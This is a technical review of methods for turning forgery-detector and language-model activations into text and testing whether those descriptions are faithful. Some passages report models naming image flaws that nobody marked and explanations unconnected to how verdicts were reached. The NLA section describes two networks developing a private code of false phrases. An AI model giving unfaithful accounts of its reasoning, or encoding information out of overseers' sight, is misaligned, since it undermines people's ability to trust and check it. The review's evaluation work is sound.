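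The real CLIP's features contain some evidence of forgery, or UniFD wouldn't work. If CLIP's vector in the first example were (c, 0.1n), the aligned features of the real and forged indoor images would be (1, −0.1) and (1, 0.1). A linear classifier could still separate them, but their cosine similarity would be 0.98, so a captioning model might well describe them in the same words.

Real networks can lose many more directions. CNN-Spot is a ResNet-50, whose final feature has 2,048 numbers, while the CLIP version that Moayeri and colleagues aligned to has 512, so an aligner between them would lose at least 1,536 independent directions. A detector's features may also vary too little to begin with. The features of Yan and colleagues' face-forgery network varied along only two main directions, so an aligner would map them close to a single plane in CLIP's space, however varied the pictures were.

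It would help to check whether the aligned features predict the detector's logit on new images. If they don't, a description of those features can't account for the score. Even if they do, the description could still be wrong, as in the "indoors" example, where the aligned features predict the logit perfectly. Fitting the aligner on real and forged images of the same scenes, as in SynthCLIC, would make that kind of mistake less likely.

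### Isolating the features behind a decision

Even a perfect aligner would translate the whole image feature, including parts that the classifier ignores. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier recognises a cat and Text-To-Concept explains the decision with the word "cushions". The paper's method, TEXTER, first tries to isolate what mattered for the decision, and produces "whisker spots" instead.

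TEXTER begins by giving each coordinate zⱼ of the image feature a contribution score:

sⱼ = zⱼ × (average of ∂logit/∂zⱼ on the straight path from 0 to z)

For a linear classifier, the derivative is always wⱼ, so the score is wⱼzⱼ. These are the products that Tan and colleagues decoded, without the constant b, but TEXTER uses them only to select the six coordinates that contribute most.

TEXTER then creates an artificial picture, the concept image, that strongly activates those six coordinates. The classifier and the aligner process crops of this picture like any other image. TEXTER compares the results with about 130 phrases that two language models suggested for the class and the photograph, and returns the closest ones.

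In transformers, single coordinates were poor units for this purpose. Yamauchi and colleagues therefore added a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the feature as a vector eight times as long with only a tenth of its entries active. This raised the share of concept images that the classifier assigned to the original class from 11% to 99% for one transformer, but lowered it from 92% to 83% for a ResNet-50.

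The main evaluation measures how well the phrases match the concept images, which favours TEXTER because it chose its phrases by that kind of similarity. A second test is more informative. It finds the part of the photograph that each phrase refers to, then tracks the class score as those parts are added to a blank image or deleted from the original. These are the results for the ResNet-50:

| Source of phrases | Score when adding (higher is better) | Score when deleting (lower is better) |
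|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.482 | 0.300 |
| Text-To-Concept | 0.481 | 0.308 |
| TEXTER | 0.490 | 0.280 |

TEXTER's advantage is small, and Text-To-Concept did no better than chance. Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't distinguish between phrases that describe the same region, such as a cat's body and its striped pattern. The test would be even less suitable for a forgery trace that covers the whole picture.

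Another weakness of concept images is that they couldn't reproduce the frequency peaks that GANs leave, even if the detector relied on them. To keep the images looking natural, TEXTER fixes the strength of every spatial frequency and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the waves line up.

The same researchers, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, dropped the concept image in a later method, FaithTrace (*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, 2026). FaithTrace finds the direction in the classifier's feature space that brings the aligned feature closer to a phrase, then calculates how fast the class logit rises along that direction. If the logit falls, the phrase is a poor explanation of the classifier's prediction.

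By this measure, on the ResNet-50, the top phrase pointed the wrong way for 39% of images with Text-To-Concept and 25% with TEXTER. On a small DINO transformer, TEXTER's rate was 63%. FaithTrace's rate was about 4% on both models, but it chooses phrases by the same measure, so a low rate was almost guaranteed.

FaithTrace still depends on the aligner. Each of its directions has the form Wᵀq for some vector q, so it is perpendicular to everything the aligner discards. In the first invented example, no phrase could influence the logit. That would at least warn a researcher who looked at the size of the influence as well as the ranking.

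### Finding named directions in the classifier's own space

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) presents language-anchored decomposition (LAD), which uses CLIP to mark where named things appear in images and then looks for matching directions in the classifier's own features. This avoids translating the classifier's features into CLIP's space.

1. A language model suggests 25 short phrases for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats.
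2. The program draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the image and measures CLIP's similarity between each marked copy and each phrase. This gives a matrix S, with a row for each position and a column for each phrase.
3. It takes the classifier's features A at the same positions and finds a matrix D, with no negative entries, that minimises ‖A − SDᵀ‖². Each column of D is then a direction for one phrase.
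4. For a new image, it keeps D fixed and works out how strongly each direction is present at each position.

Akash and colleagues measure faithfulness by adding the most important concepts back to the features and by removing them. The insertion score is high if a few concepts restore the prediction, and the deletion score is high if removing them destroys it. These are the averages over 500 ImageNet classes for a ResNet-34:

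| Method | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 |
| The same decomposition with S learned freely | 0.942 | 0.507 |
| FACE (finds concepts without names) | 0.952 | 0.939 |

CLIP's maps evidently help LAD find directions the classifier needs. But neither score measures whether those directions are named correctly. If we swapped the labels "pointy ears" and "green eyes", every number in the table would stay the same. Repeating the procedure with phrases for an unrelated class would show how much the words matter, but Akash and colleagues don't report such a test.

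LAD did worse when the evidence was in fine texture. On photographs of skin lesions its deletion score was 0.418, compared with 0.954 on photographs of the retina. The named concepts mostly marked the edge of a lesion and the skin around it, and left the texture inside, which matters for diagnosis, almost unmarked. On a vision transformer the deletion score was 0.02, partly because the classifier bases its output on a separate token that the procedure doesn't change.

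Both results are discouraging for forgery detection, because the evidence may be a faint texture and many detectors are transformers. Choosing the phrases would also be difficult. A language model asked to describe forged images would probably list well-known flaws such as distorted hands, and LAD could explain the detector only in those terms.

### Training a translator

The second approach does not use CLIP's space. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains a translator network to convert a vision model's features into a prefix for a frozen language model, much as ClipCap does with CLIP's image vector. The translator also works on features from inside the vision model, where each layer has a separate vector for each location in the image.

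The translator learns from the captioned images in Conceptual Captions. A caption describes a whole image, so during training the program averages each layer's vectors over all locations. To prepare the translator for single vectors, the program randomly leaves out some locations before averaging and also leaves out whole layers. When the translator received only the last layer of a CLIP network, leaving out layers during training raised the CIDEr score of its captions from 4.7 to 73.7. Leaving out locations as well raised the score to 75.9.

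With all layers available, DeViL scored 86.3 on CLIP features and 65.7 on features from a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. So a network trained without text can still provide enough information for reasonable captions. Dani and colleagues compare their result with the frozen variant of ClipCap, but the fine-tuned variant scored slightly higher than DeViL.

Descriptions of earlier layers were simpler and less like human captions. These are the figures for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

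| Layer | CIDEr | Different words used |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 34.6 | 3,374 |
| 39 | 54.1 | 4,395 |
| 49 | 71.2 | 5,228 |

For one photograph of zebras, the word "zebra" matched the features of layer 49, and "pattern" matched those of layer 21. This is promising for forgery detection because low-level traces may be easier to find in earlier layers.

It is harder to test whether the descriptions are faithful. DeViL can draw a heatmap of where the language model assigns a high probability to a given word, and Dani and colleagues measured how the classifier's confidence changed as they added or deleted the highlighted pixels. Grad-CAM, a standard method that uses the classifier's gradients, did better than DeViL's heatmaps in five of six comparisons. The test also evaluates only the heatmaps, not the descriptions.

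Comparing networks provides better evidence. In a picture containing the written word "pizza", the heatmap for that word highlighted the writing for the CLIP networks but not for the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Since the procedure was the same, the difference probably came from the networks. Comparing a forgery detector with the same network before its forgery training might show what information its features lost during that training.

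The translator can also miss details present in the features. CLIP's most likely label for one photograph was "American Staffordshire Terrier", with a confidence of 44%, but DeViL couldn't identify the breed. Dani and colleagues suspect that such words are too rare in the training captions. Generator noise would be a more extreme case, since DeViL, like ClipCap, isn't trained to describe what its training captions don't mention.

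DeViL also never uses the classifier's weights. Its translator, a 12-layer transformer, might extract a faint trace of a cat from a feature even if the detector gives that trace no weight. DeViL's sentences are therefore evidence of what a feature contains, and only indirectly of what the detector uses.

### Work on forgery detectors so far

Most research on the internal features of forgery detectors has not named those features automatically. In *Why Fake?*, Vanian, Doumanoglou and Zarpalas (2026) extracted concept directions from a detector built on the Xception network, but named them by hand. In *The Deepfake Detective*, Sahoo and Junkin (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to a detector built on the image encoder of Qwen2-VL. Some of the resulting features appeared to correspond to known flaws in face forgeries, but Sahoo and Junkin left a full labelling to future work.

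*DF-CBM* (Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues, 2026) builds a new detector that can only use named concepts. The detector predicts six kinds of facial flaw from frozen CLIP features and calculates its logit from those predictions. This makes the last step easy to follow, but the method doesn't explain any existing detector.

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) may be the easiest method to try on an existing detector, since it needs neither an aligner nor a translator. It names a neuron by running unlabelled images through the network and finding the word whose CLIP similarity to those images best matches the neuron's activity. One could treat the detector's logit as the neuron. As with Willi and colleagues' photographic cues, a close match wouldn't show that the detector uses what the word describes.

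## What changes when the decoder is trained on explanations of forgeries?

A language model trained on explanations of forgeries can write sentences such as "The person has blurry hairlines", which decoders trained on ordinary captions would rarely produce. The reasons it gives often match what people see in the image. There is much less evidence that they match what the detector used, because the people who wrote the training explanations looked at the images, not at the detector.

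### From M2F2-Det's features to a sentence

Guo, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Vision-Language Model in Face Forensics*, built M2F2-Det, which gives a face image both a probability of forgery and a written explanation. It works as follows:

1. The deepfake encoder, an ordinary image network (EfficientNet-B4) trained to detect forged faces, turns the image into a grid of features.
2. The bridge adapter, a small transformer, combines these features with those from three layers of a frozen CLIP image encoder. M2F2-Det joins the adapter's output to the encoder's to form a feature grid F.
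3. CLIP's text encoder processes the words "forged face" together with some learned tokens. The similarity between the resulting vector and CLIP's feature for each image patch gives a map M of the places that look forged.
4. M2F2-Det multiplies F by M at each position, averages the result after one more layer, and calculates the probability from that average.
5. For the explanation, a small network converts F into a single token H_F, and another converts CLIP's patch features into 576 tokens H_V. Vicuna-7B, an open language model, receives all of these along with a question such as "Is this image real or fake?"

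Vicuna then generates the answer one token at a time, as GPT-2 does in ClipCap, but with a second source of input. The probability of forgery and the explanation both start from F, but neither is calculated from the other, so they can disagree. The supplement to *Rethinking Vision-Language Model in Face Forensics* acknowledges that the text may describe an image as fake when the probability is low. Users can also switch off the language model without affecting detection.

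Guo and colleagues train the system in three stages. They first train the detector on the labels "real" and "fake", then freeze it. Next they train only the small networks that produce H_V and H_F, and finally they train these networks together with LoRA corrections to Vicuna. The explanations can't have influenced what the detector looks for, because it was frozen before they were used.

The explanations come from DD-VQA, a set of 14,782 questions and answers about FaceForensics++ images. Crowd workers wrote the answers, using common sense and the flaws they could see. For forgeries with no easily described flaw, Guo and colleagues added the sentence "Based on the learned representation, this image is fake" to the training text. This sentence explains little, but it may describe the detector more accurately than a comment on a facial feature such as the eyebrows would.

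### Detection and the written verdict

M2F2-Det detects forgeries well. On heavily compressed FaceForensics++ videos, its accuracy was 93.83% and its AUROC was 0.966, compared with an AUROC of 0.910 for the deepfake encoder alone. In a separate test on four collections it hadn't trained on, its AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.977, and it had the best result on two of them.

Guo and colleagues also checked whether the written answers called the right DD-VQA images fake:

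| Model | Accuracy of the written verdict (%) |
|---|---|
| LLaVA (CLIP features passed to a language model), no forgery training | 51.41 |
| LLaVA, trained on DD-VQA | 86.41 |
| M2F2-Det without H_F | 85.11 |
| M2F2-Det | 95.23 |

The detector's token clearly affects the verdict. But Vicuna reaches 85% without it, so it can also judge the image from CLIP's features alone, and the flaws it names may come from those features. The comparison measures only verdicts. To test whether the reasons depend on the detector, one could keep H_V fixed, replace H_F with the token from another image, and see which named flaws change.

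Guo and colleagues also measured how much the explanations overlapped with the crowd workers' answers, using CIDEr and four similar scores, and M2F2-Det did best. One of its explanations mentions "stains and flaws" on a person's face, and an earlier model trained on DD-VQA also mentioned stains for the same picture. The face may have stains, but the models could equally have learned this wording from the crowd workers, much as ClipCap learned to caption a bedroom with a property advertisement.

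### How a wrong reason can lower the loss

Nothing in ClipCap's training rewarded mentioning compression or generator noise. A decoder trained on DD-VQA has the opposite problem, because its loss rewards naming a visible flaw whenever an image is forged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that crowd workers mention blurry eyebrows for 40% of forged faces and no real ones, and that a detector recognises forgeries only by their compression, so H_F shows only whether a face is forged. If H_V doesn't show the state of the eyebrows clearly, the loss is lowest when the language model gives "blurry eyebrows" a probability of 40% for every forged face. If no other flaw is more common, a program that always picks the most likely words will then mention blurry eyebrows for every forged face, although this is correct for only 40% of them and the detector never uses eyebrows.

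More training on the same explanations wouldn't fix this. *Explainable Deepfake Detection with Feature-robust Augmentation and Evidence-grounded Explanation Optimization* (2026) notes that imitating reference explanations makes text plausible without explicitly discouraging factual errors. It therefore trains the model to prefer the reference over altered versions that leave out evidence or add irrelevant details. That should make the text describe the image more accurately, but the reference still has no connection to the detector's computation.

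Readers are also more likely to mistake this decoder's output for the reason a detector gave a high score, because "blurry hairlines" sounds like such a reason and a caption like "A woman with a surprised look on her face" doesn't.

### Scoring explanations against human annotations

Most benchmarks in this area test multimodal language models, which accept both images and text and do the detection themselves. *FakeBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) pairs 3,000 forged images from ten generators with a reference list of flaws for each. GPT-4V drafted the lists after being told that the images were fake. Human experts then corrected them, but only for images they had recognised as forged. The references therefore list only visible flaws and include none of the invisible traces that some detectors rely on.

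The overall score averages two parts. One measures the overlap in words and meaning between an explanation and the reference. For the other, GPT-4 rates how complete, precise and relevant the explanation is. Li and colleagues scored 14 models twice, once after telling them that the image was fake and once when they had to reach a verdict themselves. A separate test measured how many forged images each model detected. These are four of the models:

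| Model | Forged images detected (%) | Explanation score, told "fake" | Explanation score, not told |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 59.87 | 0.573 | 0.460 |
| InstructBLIP | 67.80 | 0.541 | 0.464 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.13 | 0.519 | 0.318 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.00 | 0.483 | 0.357 |

Claude 3 Haiku identified only about one in twenty forged images as fake, yet its explanations ranked third of the 14 when it was given the answer. It may have detected real flaws without concluding that the images were forged. Since a model can give a good explanation for a verdict it would almost never have reached itself, a high explanation score is weak evidence of how a model reached its verdict. GPT-4V's first place should also be treated with some caution because it drafted the references.

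These models are old by now, but newer ones also name many flaws that annotators didn't find. Jiang-Lin, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TriDF*, had people mark the flaws in forged images, video and audio of people, and score invented flaws separately from detection. Chen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Judge*, report these results for three commercial models from 2025:

| Model | Marked flaws that it named (%) | Named flaws that nobody had marked (%) | Answers with at least one unmarked flaw (%) |
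|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.1 | 69.8 | 96.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.1 | 55.7 | 93.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.9 | 72.4 | 99.8 |

Some of the unmarked flaws may be real ones that the annotators missed. The last column is also strict, because a single unmarked flaw is enough to fail an otherwise accurate answer.

Scores based on overlapping words can be high even when two explanations contradict each other, because sentences like "The eyes are blurry" and "The eyes are sharp" share most of their words. In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model to rate explanations from 1 to 5 based on the image. When choosing the better of two explanations, the model agreed with human annotators 98.9% of the time, although the test included only cases on which two annotators agreed.

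This judge receives only the image, the correct label and the explanation, so it would give the same explanation the same rating for two detectors with entirely different weights. The GPT-4o judge in *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) has the same limit. It rates five qualities, including factual accuracy and logical consistency, but none concerns how the model reached its verdict.

### When the annotators are right and the explanation is wrong

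Many detectors apparently don't use the flaws that people see, so agreement with annotators is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful to the detector. In *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) had annotators outline visible flaws in 3,035 forged images, from warped edges to violations of physics. The researchers then tested seven existing detectors, including CNN-Spot and UniFD. The detectors weren't consistently better on images with visible flaws than on images without any, and heatmaps of the areas that influenced their decisions overlapped poorly with the outlines.

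Xiao and colleagues also trained models to find the flaws and judge authenticity together. The models learned to find some of the flaws but still based their verdicts largely on other features. So if someone attached a language model to UniFD and its explanations matched the annotators' perfectly, they would probably describe UniFD poorly, even though they described the images accurately.

Inpainting, in which a generator fills in part of a real photograph, gives an especially clear example. A person asked to explain such a forgery would point to the inserted object. But many inpainting programs pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and this leaves faint traces everywhere. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) separates the two:

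| Image | Share called fake |
|---|---|
| Ordinary inpainted image | 0.89 |
| Inserted object replaced with the original pixels, processed background kept | 0.88 |
| Inserted object kept, background replaced with the original pixels | 0.11 |
| Real photograph passed through the autoencoder, nothing inserted | 0.91 |

The detectors responded to the background and hardly at all to the inserted object. An explanation such as "the edges of the vase look unnatural" could identify the right region, match every annotator's judgment and still be unrelated to the detector's score.

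### Does the text follow the verdict?

*Veritas* (2025) distinguishes systems that state a verdict and then explain it from those that reason first. When the verdict comes first, the model generates the explanation with the verdict already in the text, so the explanation can't have contributed to it. When the reasoning comes first, it could have contributed, though the model may still have settled on a verdict before writing anything.

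Accuracy fell for 11 of the 14 models in FakeBench when they reasoned before giving a verdict. GPT-4V dropped from 78.03% to 74.71%, and some models stopped giving usable verdicts. Li and colleagues suggest that the models may detect forgeries partly through cues invisible to people, without using the reasons they state, but leave the question open.

Hopf, Wu and Timofte (2026), in *Specialist-Generalist Fusion with Outcome-Supervised Rationales for Deepfake Detection*, come closest to testing it. Their language model receives features from a forgery detector and from its own image encoder, and it makes the decision itself. They trained it to explain first and then answer, without any human explanations. The reward depended only on the format and on whether the answer was right. These are its results on face forgeries:

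| Training | How the model answered in the test | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | Verdict only | 0.933 |
| Then explanation before verdict | Verdict only | 0.935 |
| Then verdict before explanation | Verdict only | 0.932 |
| Then explanation before verdict | Explanation, then verdict | 0.816 |

The first three results differ by less than their variation between training runs. Writing an explanation before the verdict made the ranking much worse, which Hopf and colleagues attribute to the model becoming almost completely certain once it has written its reasons. The text evidently does affect the score when it is written first. But the more accurate score comes from a run with no explanation, and an explanation generated separately doesn't record how that score was produced.

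Hopf and colleagues also masked the parts of the face that an explanation named. In 50 correctly classified images, this increased the error (1 minus the probability of the correct class) by 45% more than masking a matching unnamed region, such as the one on the other side of the face. This is some of the best evidence that a written explanation can identify a region that affects the classification. The practical size of the effect is unclear, since an error of 2.9% is 45% larger than one of 2%. Masking also removes everything in the region. If the explanation says that the eyes look glassy, the mask hides both the glassiness and any generator noise in the same pixels, so the test is stronger evidence for the location than for the stated reason.

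Researchers studying general vision-language models have gone further and edited the named object itself. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes objects from pictures, but treats the results as evidence about a model's behaviour, not as proof of how it reasons.

### What an examiner can do with the text

A written reason can be useful even if it doesn't show how the classifier reached its score, because a person can check it. For example, an examiner can zoom in to check a claim that an earring merges with the hair. A confirmed flaw is evidence about the picture, whatever produced the score. If the flaw isn't there, the examiner should discard the reason, but the score could still be correct.

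The reasons often pass this kind of check. Hopf and colleagues asked people to rate from 1 to 5 whether the flaws described in an explanation were present in the image. Their model's explanations averaged 3.57, compared with 3.83 for the crowd workers' explanations from DD-VQA.

Knowing where a face was altered also helps, and M2F2-Det's map M is better for this than its sentences. The detector directly multiplies the features behind its probability by M, so the map is part of its computation in a way that the text isn't. The map also locates altered areas fairly well, although training never included their locations. Its AUROC for this was 0.827 to 0.937 across four kinds of manipulation, compared with 0.523 to 0.711 for unmodified CLIP. The map is inexact because each position in F already contains information from other parts of the face. Still, an examiner with limited time would do well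 to start where the map is brightest.

Chen and colleagues make the language model itself inspect regions before it decides. Their method blurs a copy of the image, finds the parts where blurring reduces the model's attention most, and has the model examine them one at a time. With the open model InternVL-3.5-8B, the share of answers containing an unmarked flaw fell from 100% to 79%, and accuracy rose from 42% to 55%. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the share fell only from 99% to 96%, and accuracy hardly changed.

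Training on explanations may also improve detection. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) cites an experiment with the detector FakeVLM, in which replacing a linear classifier with written explanations raised performance on one benchmark by 2.7 points.

The benefits are greatest when a forgery has visible flaws. *Mirage* (2025) found that vision-language models did better than specialised detectors on such images but worse on forgeries without visible flaws. The survey *Fully AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that these models often give empty or far-fetched explanations for subtle differences in texture or colour. The text is therefore likely to help an examiner least on the most convincing forgeries, where the detector's score may be the only evidence.

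## How can one test whether a decoded description is true of the detector?

An examiner can check a phrase like "blurry hairlines" against the photograph. To find out whether a detector responds to blurry hairlines, one has to experiment on the detector. These are the main tests, from weakest to strongest:

1. Decode with random weights, and with weights trained on shuffled labels.
2. Repeat the decoding with refitted detectors, other decoders and other vocabularies.
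3. Predict the detector's verdicts from the decoded text, and compare the result with predictions from ordinary captions.
4. Change the named quality in the image, or remove its direction from the image feature, and measure how the score moves.

Tan and colleagues report none of these tests for the captions that led to C2P-CLIP. Most of the evidence about how such tests turn out comes from research on language models, which decodes activations, the vectors a model computes internally for each token. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used about a million examples to train activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which consists of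 two models. The first describes an activation in a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone.

### Decoding with the wrong weights

For UniFD, the simplest control is to shuffle the 768 weights among the coordinates, recompute the detection features and caption them again. Shuffling keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their connection to forgery. If the captions still describe cluttered rooms and busy streets, those words come from the decoder.

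As with lists of nearest words, a stricter control is to retrain the detector on shuffled labels. One shuffled run isn't enough, because even with 19, the actual detector has a 1 in 20 chance of producing "women" more often than all the others by luck.

Checking whether the captions change when the detector's weights change is mainly useful for ruling out descriptions that stay the same. A change means little, because ClipCap's captions can change even between adjacent video frames. Different weights will almost certainly produce different captions, whether or not the captions describe the weights.

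Controls also show how often a word appears in decoded text when it is not true of the model. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) decodes models that each have a different secret word. For one family of models, "book" appeared in 40% of the decoded texts from models with other secrets, so finding "book" in the text for the model whose secret is "book" is weak evidence that the method detected the secret. As a similar baseline, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) applies the oracle to activations from a model answering unrelated questions, such as "What is 15 times 27?", and counts how often the oracle outputs the secret anyway.

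In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, an oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem from activations that preceded the answer. It gave the same few numbers regardless of the problem, much as ClipCap kept repeating a few sentences. The paper recommends also running the decoder without any activation. Similarly, one could caption the average detection feature to see what ClipCap writes by default.

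### Refits, decoders and vocabularies

A description of what a detector does should stay the same under changes that don't affect its verdicts. Suppose two training runs produce detectors that agree on 99% of images, but one decodes to "a crowded street" and the other to "a woman on a couch". Then the difference between the captions has little to do with the verdicts.

Refitting a linear detector is an easy test to pass, since Willi and colleagues found almost identical cue profiles after refits. Changing the decoder is a harder test. Captions from a ClipCap trained on COCO should mean roughly the same as captions from one trained on Conceptual Captions. A list of nearest words should keep its theme when we delete its top entries from the vocabulary.

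However, a stable description can still be wrong. Both ClipCaps would leave out compression if neither had learned to mention it.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* shows how much a decoder's early training can matter. Before an NLA learns to rebuild activations, it learns to imitate descriptions written by Claude, which guesses what a model would be thinking at a given point in a text. The researchers trained one NLA on ordinary guesses and another on deliberately false ones, both for the same small language model:

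| Descriptions used at the start | Variation in activations reconstructed (%) | Plausible claims after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 70 | 7.6 |
| Deliberately false | 68 | 0.7 |

The two decoders reconstruct activations almost equally well, even though one makes about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. In another run, the researchers added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's descriptions. Fewer than 100 rounds of further training removed it, probably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. So this kind of training can remove a useless stock phrase and still leave false details that vary with the input.

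Larger NLAs are more accurate. According to the same article, 64% of the claims that Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made about general themes were plausible, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Repetition is weaker evidence with ClipCap, because its most repeated sentences are also its vaguest. One would first have to discount the sentences that appear in the control decodings.

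### Predicting the verdict from the text

If a decoded text describes why an image got its score, it should help someone predict that score. One can test this by training a text classifier to predict the detector's verdicts from the decoded texts, then measuring its accuracy on texts decoded from new images. The test set should include images that the detector gets wrong, to check that the classifier predicts the verdict rather than the true label.

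Here is an invented example with 1,000 test images, half of which the detector calls forged:

| Text given to the classifier | Verdicts predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Captions decoded with the detector's weights | 80 |
| Captions of the plain image | 78 |
| Captions decoded with random weights | 79 |

An accuracy of 80% is only slightly higher than what can be reached without the detector's weights. Guessing would give 50%, and plain captions, which don't involve the weights, give 78%. Captions could do this if, for instance, the real photographs showed more people, because the word "woman" would then predict the verdict whatever the detector used. Random weights give 79%, which is possible because multiplying by them keeps the information in the image feature.

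The trained weights therefore add one percentage point, or ten images out of 1,000, and even that may be due to chance. Suppose that on 100 of the images only one of the two classifiers is right, the one using trained weights on 55 and the one using random weights on 45. The standard error of the difference is then about one point, as large as the difference. We learn almost nothing about the detector from the decoding, even though the captions predict the verdict quite well.

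If the trained weights gave 95% and both controls stayed below 80%, the captions would clearly carry information about the score. But the words might not mean what they appear to mean, because a trained classifier could learn that "street" goes with forged images without the detector having anything to do with streets. The evidence would be more convincing if people, or a language model that had never seen the verdicts, could predict the verdicts from the ordinary meaning of the text.

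A true description can fail the test. "This detector responds to JPEG compression" may be true, but the description is the same for every image, so it can't predict individual verdicts by itself. To test a general description like this, one also gives the reader the image and measures whether the reader predicts verdicts better than with the image alone.

### What decoded activations add to the input

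In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) made a comparison similar to the one with plain captions, but for language models, where decoded text may only repeat what the model has just read. They used questions from earlier evaluations of decoders, such as naming a country's currency. A trained decoder with access to Llama's activations averaged 64%, the same as an ordinary Llama model that received only the input text. With Ministral, the text-only model did better, at 68% against the decoder's 61%.

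Researchers trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and answered questions from the reconstruction. This usually matched the decoder that used all the activations. A decoder may therefore succeed by recovering the input text, an explanation known as text inversion.

To separate what the examined model knows from what the decoder knows, Li and colleagues taught models facts about invented people. The input contained a person's name but not the facts. These are the results for the country of origin:

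| Facts taught to the examined model | Decoder with activations (%) | Text-only model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that fit the names | 72 | 36 |
| The same countries, shuffled | 3 | 2 |
| Invented countries | 0 | 0 |

The decoder did well only when someone could guess the country from the name. When the facts were shuffled, its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the examined model had learned. In a further test, the decoder was taught facts about invented people, but the examined model was not. The decoder still named the right favourite food 45% of the time, so it was evidently using its own knowledge.

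Activation oracles did somewhat better on shuffled facts. In Karvonen, Chua and colleagues' version of the test, their accuracy was about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained decoder, and reached 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned these facts, so the improvement probably came from the activations. But the open models could answer more than 80% of the same questions when asked directly, so the oracles recovered only a small part of the facts the models could state.

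*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used an even simpler control, running identical text through models with different secret words ("moon", "ship" and "snow"). The decoded text contained the right secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. Because the input was the same, repeating it couldn't explain the different answers.

One could adapt this design to forgery detectors by training them on known cues. Using the same set of photographs, one would train a first detector to recognise blurred copies, a second to recognise compressed copies and a third to recognise darkened ones, then decode the same image with each detector's weights. If the text for the first detector doesn't mention blur, we can't treat the absence of "blurry" from UniFD's captions as evidence about whether UniFD uses blur.

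The text-only comparison also depends on which model reads the text. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked the small model Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and an essay writer's native language. For almost all of 32 ways of phrasing the question, it did better with decoded descriptions of its own activations than with the original document. But the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the document alone. The decoded text helped the weaker model use information that was already in the document. For forgery detection, the comparison should therefore include a strong vision model that sees the image, since ClipCap's plain captions leave out much of what is visible.

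The closest parallel to predicting a detector's verdict is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers looked for odd behaviour in language models and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, a model misstated the range of a short function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

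Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then had to predict whether a given edit would substantially change the behaviour. It always had the conversation, and in some runs it could also consult decoded activations. Neither activation oracles nor NLAs improved its predictions for either of the two models examined. The NLA texts usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behaviour, but for the edits that did change the behaviour, only 0.6% of cases included an explicit statement that one caused the other. Similarly, a decoded caption might mention both blur and an artificial look without showing that blur raised the score.

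The numbers from language-model decoders may not apply to images. Many forgery traces have no obvious name, unlike a secret word or a country. The language-model decoders were also trained on the kind of vector they describe, whereas ClipCap had probably never received anything like a detection feature. UniFD's captions lack these advantages, so they need the same controls at least as much.

### Rebuilding the vector

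The built-in measure of an NLA's quality is how well the second model can rebuild the activation from the text. One could train an NLA on a detector's features and use the same measure, but it is a poor measure of whether individual statements are true.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed single claims in an NLA's descriptions and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The original descriptions scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the reconstruction detectably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. The 2% is a lower bound because the method misses many cases, but the result suggests that the gist of a text is enough for a high score.

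The two halves of an NLA can also develop a private code. In an artificial setting where Dingeto knew the true content of every activation, some false phrases reliably helped the second model reconstruct it. When a separately trained model replaced the second one, the share of false claims on which the reconstruction depended fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful. Someone who trained a text classifier on decoded captions could run the same check by having a different reader predict the verdicts.

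Denamganaï found a similar gap between identifying an activation and describing it correctly in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). A description of the right activation beat descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the true version won only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases, that is 1.5 standard errors above guessing. A caption might likewise identify an image among thousands and still be wrong about why the detector called it forged.

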